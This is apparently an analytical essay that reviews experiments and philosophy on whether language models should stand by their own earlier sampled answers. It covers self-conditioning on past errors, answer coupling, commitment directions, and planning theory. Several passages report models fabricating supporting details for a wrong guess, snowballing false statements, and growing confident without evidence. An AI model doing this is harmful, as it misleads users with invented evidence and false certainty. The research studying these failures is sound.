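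This matters for chat assistants because post-training often uses a model's own outputs. Douglas and colleagues expect such training to reduce these delusions, which has theoretical support. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that Swamy and colleagues proved that a sequence model trained while acting for itself can eventually match an expert who has private information, whereas one trained only on recordings can learn to rely on misleading cues. But Douglas and colleagues tested a three-layer network on a made-up game and left full-scale language models to future work. The theory explains how an assistant could mistake its guess for evidence, but it doesn't establish how often current assistants do this.

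### Whether the average stays where it was

One reply to the amplification argument is that a coherent model can condition on its own sampled answers without shifting them on average, because moves towards "yes" in some conversations balance moves towards "no" in others, as in Pólya's urn. If this is right, treating earlier answers as binding does not make a wrong answer about the bridge more likely overall.

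Language models do not automatically have this property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results. A company asks a model to make up results for the other 50 and then predict whether the drug works. The invented results contain no new information, so they should not change the prediction on average. If they do, the model has changed its prediction just by querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

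In a test that began with 50 simulated coin flips, most of the models kept a steady average when they generated 25 more flips but often drifted when they generated 100. GPT-4 sometimes drifted even on the shorter runs. These are old models, and people rarely ask an assistant to continue a list of coin flips.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the bridge case. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the exact probability of each option. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the shift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues suggest that these answers give the model a rough estimate of its own uncertainty.

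The shift could substantially lower accuracy. On one set of common-sense questions, the repeated procedure's answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when the model answered once normally. Adding one separately drawn answer to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 74%, so most of the loss probably came from the unusual instruction to keep answering rather than from rereading earlier answers.

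Newer models may come closer to the ideal. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for related probabilities, such as whether a report is true, whether its source is careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful or if it is careless. The law of total probability constrains how these fit together. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from this law by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. But Potash asked every question in a separate call, so no model saw its earlier answers, and judgments that are consistent across separate calls might still shift when a model rereads them.

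The reply therefore rebuts the general claim that binding shifts the average, although the average does shift in some models in practice. It doesn't rebut the claim about spread, because the average in Pólya's urn stays constant and 31% of runs still go the wrong way.

### Confidence that grows without evidence

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for unjustified confidence in models that reason before answering. Another model rated how strongly each stage of the reasoning favoured a claim, from 0 to 1. If the reasoning responded only to new considerations, the first rating should not predict which way later ratings would move. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, higher starting ratings were followed by larger upward changes. On questions from an online debating forum, the average slope was about 0.1, so a model that started at 0.8 moved up by about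 0.03 more per step than one that started at 0.5.

A cautious reasoner with good instincts would produce the same pattern, since it would start near 0.6 on claims that are nearly always true and rightly become more confident. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because a stronger pattern was associated with less accurate predictions. He et al. found no such link for questions about which scientific papers a conference would accept. Their experiment also does not separate the effect of chance on the first rating from that of a stable leaning, so it supports the amplification argument only indirectly.

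Two papers describe more directly how a random first guess could become a confident answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes an idealised model in which the first hypothesis is a random draw, each later step favours text that agrees with it, and the language model states its confidence only after reading the result. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an example in which the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. The model then made up supporting details, such as a memory of the list of recipients, and ended up confident in a wrong answer.

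The invented details do more harm than plain repetition. A reader who sees "no" nine times may suspect it is one answer repeated, but nine sentences about mason's accounts and unfinished arches look like separate pieces of evidence, even though they may all depend on the same random draw.

### When an earlier answer is real evidence

A model would also be wrong to ignore its earlier answers completely. Suppose the user had pasted in a page from a guidebook, the model read it and answered "no", and the page has since dropped out of the transcript. If the model, with the page in view, was nine times as likely to answer "no" when the bridge was unfinished as when it was complete, then its present probability of 40% for "unfinished" should rise to about 86%. The present odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 6 to 1. In the box example, the earlier answer is like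 a note from a previous player who had looked inside.

If the model still has all the information it had when it answered, its sampled answer gives it no further evidence about the bridge. With the same weights and the same text, it would answer "no" 40% of the time whether or not the bridge was finished. The user doesn't have the model's weights, so the answer can give her evidence about the bridge that it can't give the model.

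Reasoning can make an old answer informative even if no document has gone missing. A model may multiply two long numbers correctly over several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning and then give only the product. If the service removes the reasoning, the model probably can't get the same result without reasoning again, so it should trust the product in the transcript over its immediate guess. Treating the product as a mere intervention would discard that information. If the hidden reasoning only went back and forth about the bridge and recalled nothing useful, the old answer adds little information.

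Ortega and colleagues accept a related limit on their argument. When the rest of the conversation reveals most of what the experts knew, treating an output as evidence or as an intervention leads to nearly the same predictions. Once the user has produced the toll record from 1295, how the model interprets its old "no" hardly matters, provided it gives the record proper weight. The danger is greatest when the conversation contains little other information about the question.

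A model would therefore need information about what an answer was based on to determine how much weight to give it. A bare "no" in the transcript doesn't provide this. A developer could preserve the reasoning or have the system record which sources the model used. A "guess" label would also help if it were accurate.

### Answers with little chance in them

When an answer has a probability of 0.99, chance has little effect on the draw. The variance of a single draw is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the model repeats that answer ten times without any independent check, the average still has a variance of 0.0099, which is less than the 0.024 for the average of ten independent draws at 0.6.

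Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, derive a similar result for whole texts. At each token, they take the difference between what the software drew and the probabilities the model had assigned, then add up these differences. The total averages zero for any model, simply because the software draws according to the probabilities. (This martingale is therefore no evidence that a model's answers about a bridge stay steady.) The expected squared size of the total is the average, over possible texts, of

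$$\sum_t \bigl(1-p(y_t)\bigr)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of the token drawn at step $t$. A choice between 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.48 on average, and one between 0.99 and 0.01 adds about 0.02. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the formula on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

But small amounts of chance add up in a long reply. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.99 at each of two hundred steps, only about 13% of replies will use it every time. Most departures just change the wording, but one in the middle of the reasoning could change the conclusion. The amplification argument therefore depends on an answer's probability across complete runs, rather than its probability just before the model gives it.

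### Standing by an answer without repeating it

The argument is sound when an uncertain answer determines later ones, because errors then come in groups and repetition hides them from the user. But it assumes that a binding answer must be repeated. If a speaker may openly retract what she said, a model could be bound by its "no" and still answer "yes" the next time.

Suppose that whenever the question comes up again, the system samples nine new answers from copies of the conversation that leave out the old one, adopts the majority answer, and has the model acknowledge any change. The later answer is then right 73% of the time, the same as if the first answer had never bound the model. But the model has to take back its first answer in about 45% of conversations, and in roughly a third of those it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A user would soon lose patience with this. The model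 would have less to take back if it hedged its first answer.

Binding a model to its past answers also doesn't require it to be more confident in them. A commitment store need not match the speaker's beliefs, so a model could have to either defend its "no" to the user or withdraw it, while still giving "unfinished" a probability of 0.4. The false certainty in the box example comes from treating a guess as evidence, and a program can make that mistake without being committed to anything.

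The argument therefore counts against repeating an uncertain factual answer because one has already given it. It has much less force in the other two cases. If the model keeps calling the character "Marta", the story will differ from one with "Ines", but no error has spread, because neither name was wrong. And a user who has been promised a reminder on Friday wants what happens on Friday to depend on that promise, regardless of how the software sampled the words.

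## How strongly models follow their own earlier answers

The argument about amplified errors holds only if a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. Several groups have measured how strong this dependence is, usually by changing an earlier answer, keeping the rest of the conversation the same, and recording what the model does next.

If the change has an effect, it could have quite different explanations. Suppose a user asks whether the bridge was complete before 1300, and then whether it is older than a church finished in 1300. A model might give the same answer to both because the questions are equivalent, as a coherent speaker would. It might also match its answers only because it continues patterns in its input, in which case it would repeat mistakes as readily as truths, whatever the questions meant. Or it might give an answer extra weight because the answer is its own. That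 would look more like commitment, and the effect should disappear if the input attributes the answer to someone else.

### The effect of one answer on a different question

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how an answer to one question changes the answer to another about the same thing. He chose 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each category. The questions about a food were whether the model would call it a fruit, a vegetable or a nut, and whether it is healthy, sweet or a snack. Pairing the six questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs for each item and 3,600 in all. Armstrong put them to 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, 19 with post-training and three without. In the main version, he told the models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

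He didn't let the model answer the first question. He wrote "Yes" or "No" into its turn himself, asked the second question, and calculated the log-odds of "yes" from the model's probabilities. Doing this once with each inserted answer gives what he calls the coupling of the pair:

$$\kappa=\ell(\text{second}\mid\text{first}=\text{Yes})-\ell(\text{second}\mid\text{first}=\text{No})$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question. The two transcripts differ in a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in $\ell$. The coupling is positive if a first "yes" makes a second "yes" more likely than a first "no" does, and negative if less likely.

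To see what such a number would mean for a user, suppose a model would answer "yes" to each of two questions about the bridge with probability 0.6, or log-odds of 0.405. If its answers are independent, they agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Now suppose that a first "yes" adds 1 to the log-odds of the second and a first "no" subtracts 1, which is a coupling of 2. The log-odds become 1.405 or −0.595, so a second "yes" has a probability of 0.80 after a "yes" and 0.36 after a "no". The probability that the two answers agree rises to

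$$0.6\times0.80+0.4\times0.64\approx0.74$$

With a coupling of −2, it would fall to 0.29.

These figures alone don't show whether the model is behaving well. A figure of 0.74 is too low if the second question is about the church finished in 1300, because the answers should always agree, but too high if the question is whether there are trout in the river, because the first answer has no bearing on that.

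The same shift matters much less when the model is nearly certain:

| Probability of a second "yes" when asked alone | After a first "yes" | After a first "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.973 |

Many of Armstrong's questions were of the second kind. In about two thirds of the pairs he tested on post-trained models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when he asked that question alone. This helps explain why switching the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of only 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models.

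### Coherence or repetition

Coherence sometimes requires that giving one answer make a speaker less likely to give another. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit is probably using a botanist's standard, and should then be less willing to call it a vegetable. A cook would call it a vegetable rather than a fruit. The first answer isn't evidence about tomatoes, but it shows which standard the speaker has adopted, and she has a good reason to keep to that standard for the next question.

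The second-smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead repeated the word it had answered with before, largely regardless of the question. Every pair that Armstrong evaluated on it had a positive coupling, and switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by 71 percentage points on average. For example, a "yes" to "fruit" made the model more likely to say "yes" to "vegetable".

Larger models did not generally behave like this. In 15 of the 19 models with post-training, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a first "yes" more often made a second "yes" less likely. In the three models without post-training, between 63% and 93% of pairs did. Some of the negative couplings may be coherent, as with the tomato, but Armstrong did not mark which pairs should have a positive coupling, so his figures don't show how many are.

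One of Armstrong's results is hard to explain as coherence. When he told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The model's role doesn't change how his questions bear on each other, such as whether most politicians are honest and whether most are trustworthy, so at least one of the two patterns must be largely unjustified. For the other five models he tested in both roles, the share changed by about 17 percentage points at most.

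### One direction inside the model

Armstrong also looked for the internal cause. A model's state at each position is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each question, he recorded the state at the inserted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state. He calls the result, which points from "No" to "Yes", a commitment direction. The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

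He then averaged the directions over many questions to get one shared direction for each model, and removed it. For every position in the text, across a band of layers, he changed the state $h$ as follows:

$$h\leftarrow h-\bigl((h\cdot u)-m\bigr)\,u$$

In this formula, $u$ is the shared direction, $h\cdot u$ measures how far the state lies along it, and $m$ is the average of $h\cdot u$ in ordinary text. After the change, every state lies equally far along $u$, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish a transcript with "Yes" from one with "No". At most 17% of the coupling remained in any post-trained model, even when Armstrong sorted the pairs by how confident the model was. Removing a random direction in the same way left at least 75% of the coupling.

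This is strong evidence about how the influence works, because Armstrong intervened on the model and did not just observe it. But the word "commitment" suggests more than he found. By construction, the direction is whatever distinguishes having "Yes" at a certain place in the text from having "No" there. It also seems to carry part of a general leaning towards one word or the other. When Armstrong removed it from Qwen3-1.7B, 40% of the model's answers to single questions flipped, although there was no earlier answer for them to depend on. (That was with a milder version of the procedure that left the first token of the text alone. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of such answers.)

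Much the same internal record of an earlier "yes" can make a later "yes" more likely in one release of a model and less likely in another. Armstrong pushed the state a fixed distance along the direction from "No" towards "Yes" and recorded which way the second answer moved. In the version of Qwen3-4B without post-training, the answer moved towards "No" on none of the questions. It did so on 14% of questions in the ordinary post-trained version, and on 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which its developers built from the same starting model. The share also rose with post-training in the other two model families he could compare before and after it.

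Armstrong imposed the models' first answers, which he lists as a limitation. This matters less for any single conversation than for his averages, since a model computes the same probabilities from the same transcript whoever supplied the words. A model that assigns 99% probability to chess being a game would almost never deny it, but half of Armstrong's transcripts for that question contain the denial. His averages therefore give a lot of weight to answers that the model would hardly ever sample. All his questions also took one-word answers, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

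### When a model sees its own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, let the models answer first, sampling at temperature 1. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, asking it which of two latitudes was that of a given city. On the next turn, the model received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with its first answer, opposed it, or was blank. In half the conditions, the researchers also replaced the model's first answer in the transcript with "xx". Then they asked for a final answer.

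The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the advice opposed its first answer, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed its answer when the advice was blank and its first answer was shown. When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, it gave a different answer about one time in eight, judging by the averages, as one would expect from a second random draw.

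There is nothing wrong with keeping an answer when no new information has arrived, and most users would prefer it. But the model also became more confident. Kumaran and colleagues compared its final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give, starting from its initial confidence and taking the stated accuracy of the advice at face value. If the model was 70% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagreed, for instance, its confidence should drop to 50%. The table gives the average difference from this ideal, where positive numbers mean too much confidence:

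| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Agrees | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Opposes | +0.09 | −0.30 |

The top row shows the clearest result. The model's own answer contained no new information about the city, yet after seeing it, the model's confidence was 0.21 too high. Being committed to that answer would not require the extra confidence.

The bottom row shows that the model had the reverse problem when its answer was hidden: it gave far too much weight to disagreement. Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% carries no information on a question with two options, but the model usually switched when such advice opposed an answer in which it was less than 77% confident. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice, while its response to supporting advice was close to ideal. When its answer was visible,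 the two errors partly cancelled out, and its final confidence was closer to what it should have been.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the answer in its earlier turn. They asked it which of two numbers is even, a question it could always answer, and wrote the wrong answer into that turn. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the turn contained its own answer. So it does consider the question again, at least when the question is easy.

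The effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The model departed from its first answer 33.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 31.3% when it could not. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing commitment, because the weight the model gave the answer depended on whose it was said to be. But the evidence would justify the opposite pattern, since only a second model's answer could give the model new information about the city.

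Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. There may be a simpler explanation. People who write "my answer is b" usually go on to defend b, and a model trained on such text could have learned to do the same whenever an answer is labelled as its own. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not show whether the model would openly take an answer back, because the instructions only allowed it to state a final choice.

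GPT-4o and o1-preview had the same bias towards a visible first answer, though much stronger models have since replaced both. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for a related bias in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* and found that the models may rate options more favourably after choosing them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described how false statements can snowball when a model makes more of them to support its first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model's mistakes can also make new ones more likely in a task where it has no earlier claim to defend. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the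 new total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have made a mistake in about 14% of them.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell. This may have been because the transcript was getting longer, which is known to make models less reliable, or because the mistakes in it made further mistakes more likely.

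To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, varied the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier totals were right, many models were still less accurate than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model's earlier outputs, including its errors, make similar outputs more likely.

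Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up any pattern in their input, including a pattern of wrong sums.

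This effect looks like imitation. Coherence can't explain it, because a wrong total at turn 40 gives the model no reason to add wrongly at turn 100. Nor does making mistakes commit a speaker, in any sensible sense, to making more of them.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. First, post-training rewarded these models for getting tasks right, which may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever is in the text. Second, the system removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models worked out each turn without referring to their old answers.

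Other remedies helped less. Models without such training still showed the effect when asked to write out their steps. Asking Gemma 3 to recheck the whole sum on each turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

Because adding numbers is very different from what most people use models for, Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts at more realistic tasks, which other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures in a test of general assistants, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

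### A wrong number in the record

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up this work with a task in which relying on earlier answers makes more sense. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning and at temperature 0, had to process records one at a time and number each one. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's latest line to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high about twenty steps later. In another 20 runs, he put the correct count before each later message, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

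Counting normally means continuing from the last number, and Serval notes that the task asked for this. So it was not unreasonable for the model to rely on its previous line as a record, though it would be unreasonable to rely on an old guess about the bridge. Still, the earlier lines were all available, and a careful check would have shown that the count had jumped by eleven.

Serval then put irrelevant text before every message, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When Serval also put the correct count before every message, the model never lost count. A single reminder after the first mistake helped much less. Of the 14 runs that lasted long enough afterwards to judge, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, four recovered for longer but lost count again, and four stayed correct to the end.

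This suggests that one correction in a transcript may not be enough when many of the model's own lines contradict it. If the same is true in ordinary chats, a user who has shown that the bridge was complete by 1295 might have to say so again later. But the result comes from one small model doing one artificial task, and Serval does not establish how often a reminder has to appear.

Earlier mistakes also don't explain every late mistake in Serval's results. The model had to recognise records it had seen before, and it got worse at this after step 200, even when he counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the run. Self-conditioning can't have caused these late errors, but there were only five on each of the two computers he used, too few for a firm conclusion.

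### Early leanings within a chain of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering also follows its own earlier text. In the experiment by He and colleagues, early leanings tended to grow from step to step. The effect was strongest for claims from the debating forum, with an average slope of about 0.1, compared with 0.086 for predictions about which papers a conference would accept and 0.037 for forecasting questions.

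If these slopes stayed the same at every step, a gap between two starting points would grow by about a fifth over five steps in forecasting and by more than 60% in the debates. Two runs that began at 0.50 and 0.60 on a debating question would be about 0.16 apart after five steps, without any new information in either run.

Instructions made little difference overall. The average slope was 0.082 when He and colleagues told models to hold on to their initial view, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.072 when they asked for critical thinking. These differences are within the margin of error. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, the slopes were close to zero on forecasting questions, with 12 of the 18 negative, but all 18 were positive on conference papers, and some were larger than for ordinary reasoning.

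He and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In ordinary reasoning about forecasts, the fitted line was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero but above it by a slope of only 0.04, where a model would have done better by predicting 50% every time.

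That comparison is between combinations of model and prompt, so something else could cause both the steeper slopes and the worse forecasts. The link remained after He and colleagues controlled for differences between models, prompts and subjects. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to train a model to have a slope nearer zero and see whether its forecasts improve.

This finding and Sinha and colleagues' result that reasoning removes the influence of old mistakes can both be true. A model may reason about the bridge from scratch, ignoring the "no" it gave two turns ago, and still stick to the first idea that comes up in the new reasoning, which is as much a random draw as the "no" was.

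### What the influence does not settle

Earlier answers do change later ones, sometimes by enough to matter to a user, but the strength of that influence doesn't determine how far an answer binds the model. If it did, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would mostly have to follow a "yes" with another "yes" when it is an assistant, and avoid doing so when it is answering a survey. A developer could also release a model from nearly everything it had said by removing Armstrong's direction from its internal states. But a user who had planned a trip around the model's answer would be in the same position before and after the removal, with the same grounds for complaint if the answer turned out to be wrong.

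The effect of ownership in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is a better candidate, but it differs from commitment in important ways. A speaker who is bound by her answer should give it up when she meets good evidence against it, but not because of advice that is no better than chance. She also remains bound when she can no longer see what she said. Gemma 3 held on to its answers too firmly when they were visible and abandoned them too easily when they were hidden.

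Some influence from earlier answers is still necessary. A model that has named a character "Marta" can use that name in the next chapter only if the earlier text affects what it writes. The experiments show that earlier text can have this effect, but that the effect can be too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Whether the model should keep the name depends on the writer's purpose.

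## When an arbitrary answer is worth keeping

A writer who accepts a model's suggestion of "Marta" for her heroine has no better reason to choose it than "Ines". She would still be right to complain if the model switched to "Ines" three chapters later. Since the names are equally good, the reason to keep "Marta" must come from something other than its merits. Whatever that reason is, it makes the best case for treating a chance output as binding on a model.

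### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined selections of this sort in their paper "Picking and Choosing" (1977). In their sense, we choose when our preferences determine which option we take, and we pick when we are indifferent between the options but take one anyway. In *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Sunstein says the paper deeply influenced his work and adds that picking has the advantage of being easier.

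The classic examples of arbitrary choice are Al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates and Buridan's ass between two equal piles of hay. Few real options are identical, but as a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, people still often pick arbitrarily because they don't know how the options differ or because the differences don't affect what the options are worth to them.

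According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person whose reasons fail to single out one option must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Sampling is such a process, so the fact that a random draw produced "Marta" doesn't count against the name. A novelist who picked it herself would have had no better grounds. But when a model samples "no" in the bridge case, a random draw settles a question that evidence could have settled.

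An arbitrary choice can matter a great deal once someone has made it. Suppose two friends are meeting at a station with two equally convenient entrances, and he texts her "north". Either entrance would have done before the message. Now she has to go to the north one or miss him, and her reason for going there is as good as if she had carefully compared the two.

### What settled plans are for

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people settle things in advance. Deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment to act arrives. People also need to coordinate, with others and with themselves at later times. His example is his own plan to fly home on Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how he will get to the airport, but it rules out the afternoon limousine because he has also arranged to see an old friend that afternoon. His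 wife's plans for meeting him also depend on his flying home then.

Reopening one decision can unsettle several others. Suppose someone who has decided to go to the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might stick with the theatre, or she might switch to a concert for a gain too small to justify the trouble of rethinking her evening. Ideally she would reconsider only when the gain exceeds the trouble. But working this out every time would take the effort she is trying to save, so she relies on habits, which Bratman counts as reasonable if they serve her well enough in the long run. It can then be reasonable for her to go to the theatre even though she would have chosen the concert if deciding from scratch.

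Keeping an arbitrary choice saves deliberation, but that probably matters less for a language model, which can generate a new name in a fraction of a second. Coordination matters more. Bratman is more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans, and a writer working with a model is in a similar position. She can't plan for a ring engraved with the heroine's initial, M, to appear in chapter nine if the model may be calling the heroine Ines by then.

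Although Bratman values stable plans, he thinks a person should change hers when doing so would obviously be better, even after counting the trouble, unless she has some special reason to distrust her judgment. He disagrees with Edward McClennen about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. McClennen thinks you should follow through, because people with a policy of following through get the million. Bratman thinks that by the afternoon you have no reason to drink, because drinking would no longer gain you anything.

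He conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner, unlike a person, may be able to adopt whichever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run, even if it sometimes makes the system keep a plan that is plainly worse. A person who adopted such a policy for its good results would have to follow it even when they could see that the results this time would be bad, whereas the designer only has to compare policies. On these grounds, a developer might have a model keep every name it introduces until the user asks for a change.

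### Why not change it back?

However, forming a plan doesn't create a reason where there was none. In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, Broome (2001) imagines that you have no reason for or against doing something and happen to decide to do it. If your decision were a reason, it would be the only one, so it would follow that you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that you could create an "ought" this way. He calls this the bootstrapping objection, following Bratman. By the same argument, sampling "Marta" cannot by itself make it true that the heroine ought to be called Marta.

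If the two names are exactly equal in value, the writer should keep "Marta" because switching to "Ines" takes effort. Let $v$ be the value of each name and $c > 0$ the effort of correcting the text, in the same units. Switching then yields $v-c$, which is less than $v$ however small $c$ is.

This answer fails when the options are too different to weigh against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month painting course. Neither is better for her. A seventh day would improve the holiday but still not make it better than the course. If the two had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday better. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and a small drawback to one does not settle the choice between them.

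Suppose a writer can't decide whether to make her heroine a baker's daughter or a smuggler. The two books would be quite different, and she can't rank them. Each time she changes her mind, she has a week of rewriting to do.

| Changes so far | The book | Weeks lost | Was the latest change for the worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baker's daughter | 0 | |
| 1 | smuggler | 1 | no, the books are incommensurable |
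| 2 | baker's daughter | 2 | no, for the same reason |
| 3 | smuggler | 3 | no |
| 4 | baker's daughter | 4 | no |

She ends up with the book she started with and four fewer weeks to write it, which is clearly worse than never having changed. The philosopher Seamus Bradley discusses the principle that seems to permit this: rule out an option if, and only if, a better one is available. If the writer could choose among all five rows at once, the principle would exclude the last, because the first is better. When she decides one step at a time, it excludes nothing, because the first row is no longer available.

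Broome's own case is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice Isaac. Abraham can't weigh obedience to God against his son's life, so he may set out for the mountain. He may also turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because Isaac no longer trusts him.

Broome concludes that intending to do something gives you no reason to do it, but does require you to do it unless you deliberately repudiate the intention. You need no reason to repudiate it. A writer violates this requirement if she forgets that her heroine is a baker's daughter and writes a smuggling scene, but not if she decides to start again. This is close to the difference between contradicting a statement and openly withdrawing it. A model that drifts from "Marta" to "Ines" without comment has done the equivalent of forgetting. But Broome's requirement would still let the writer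 change her book four times, as long as she meant to each time.

Bratman's theory does forbid this, because it includes a general pressure to stick to a plan when nothing is wrong with it. Kieran Setiya has asked why anyone should care about conforming to such rules in every case, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational and Social Agency*. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, answers that practical benefits are only part of the explanation, and that stability is also part of governing one's own life over time. That may be a good answer for people, but it is hard to apply to a model unless it has something like a life of its own to govern.

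Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that a plan is needed. In their example, someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never makes the difference to whether she finishes the memo. She has to stop at some point, but she need not plan when. Likewise, the writer could change her mind once or twice, provided she settles down in time to finish the book.

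A model that sampled the heroine's name afresh for each chapter would often change it partway through the story, even though each draw, taken by itself, would be as good as the first. With ten chapters and two equally probable names, all ten chapters would agree in about one story in 500, and the name would change 4.5 times on average. Even if "Marta" came up nine times in ten, only 35% of the stories would use one name throughout.

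### A past self with no authority

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects the idea that you have any special duty to be consistent with your past self. He starts with a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a group of physicists who disagree about quantum mechanics does not. Hedden thinks this is only because the physicists have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, it would be irrational for them to disagree too.

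Hedden holds that what you ought to think now does not depend directly on what you thought at other times. He also holds that you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. MIT's profile of him, *Using reason, again and again*, compares past selves to teammates.

One of his arguments uses a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. But we can tell what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence alone, so rationality doesn't seem to depend on personal identity.

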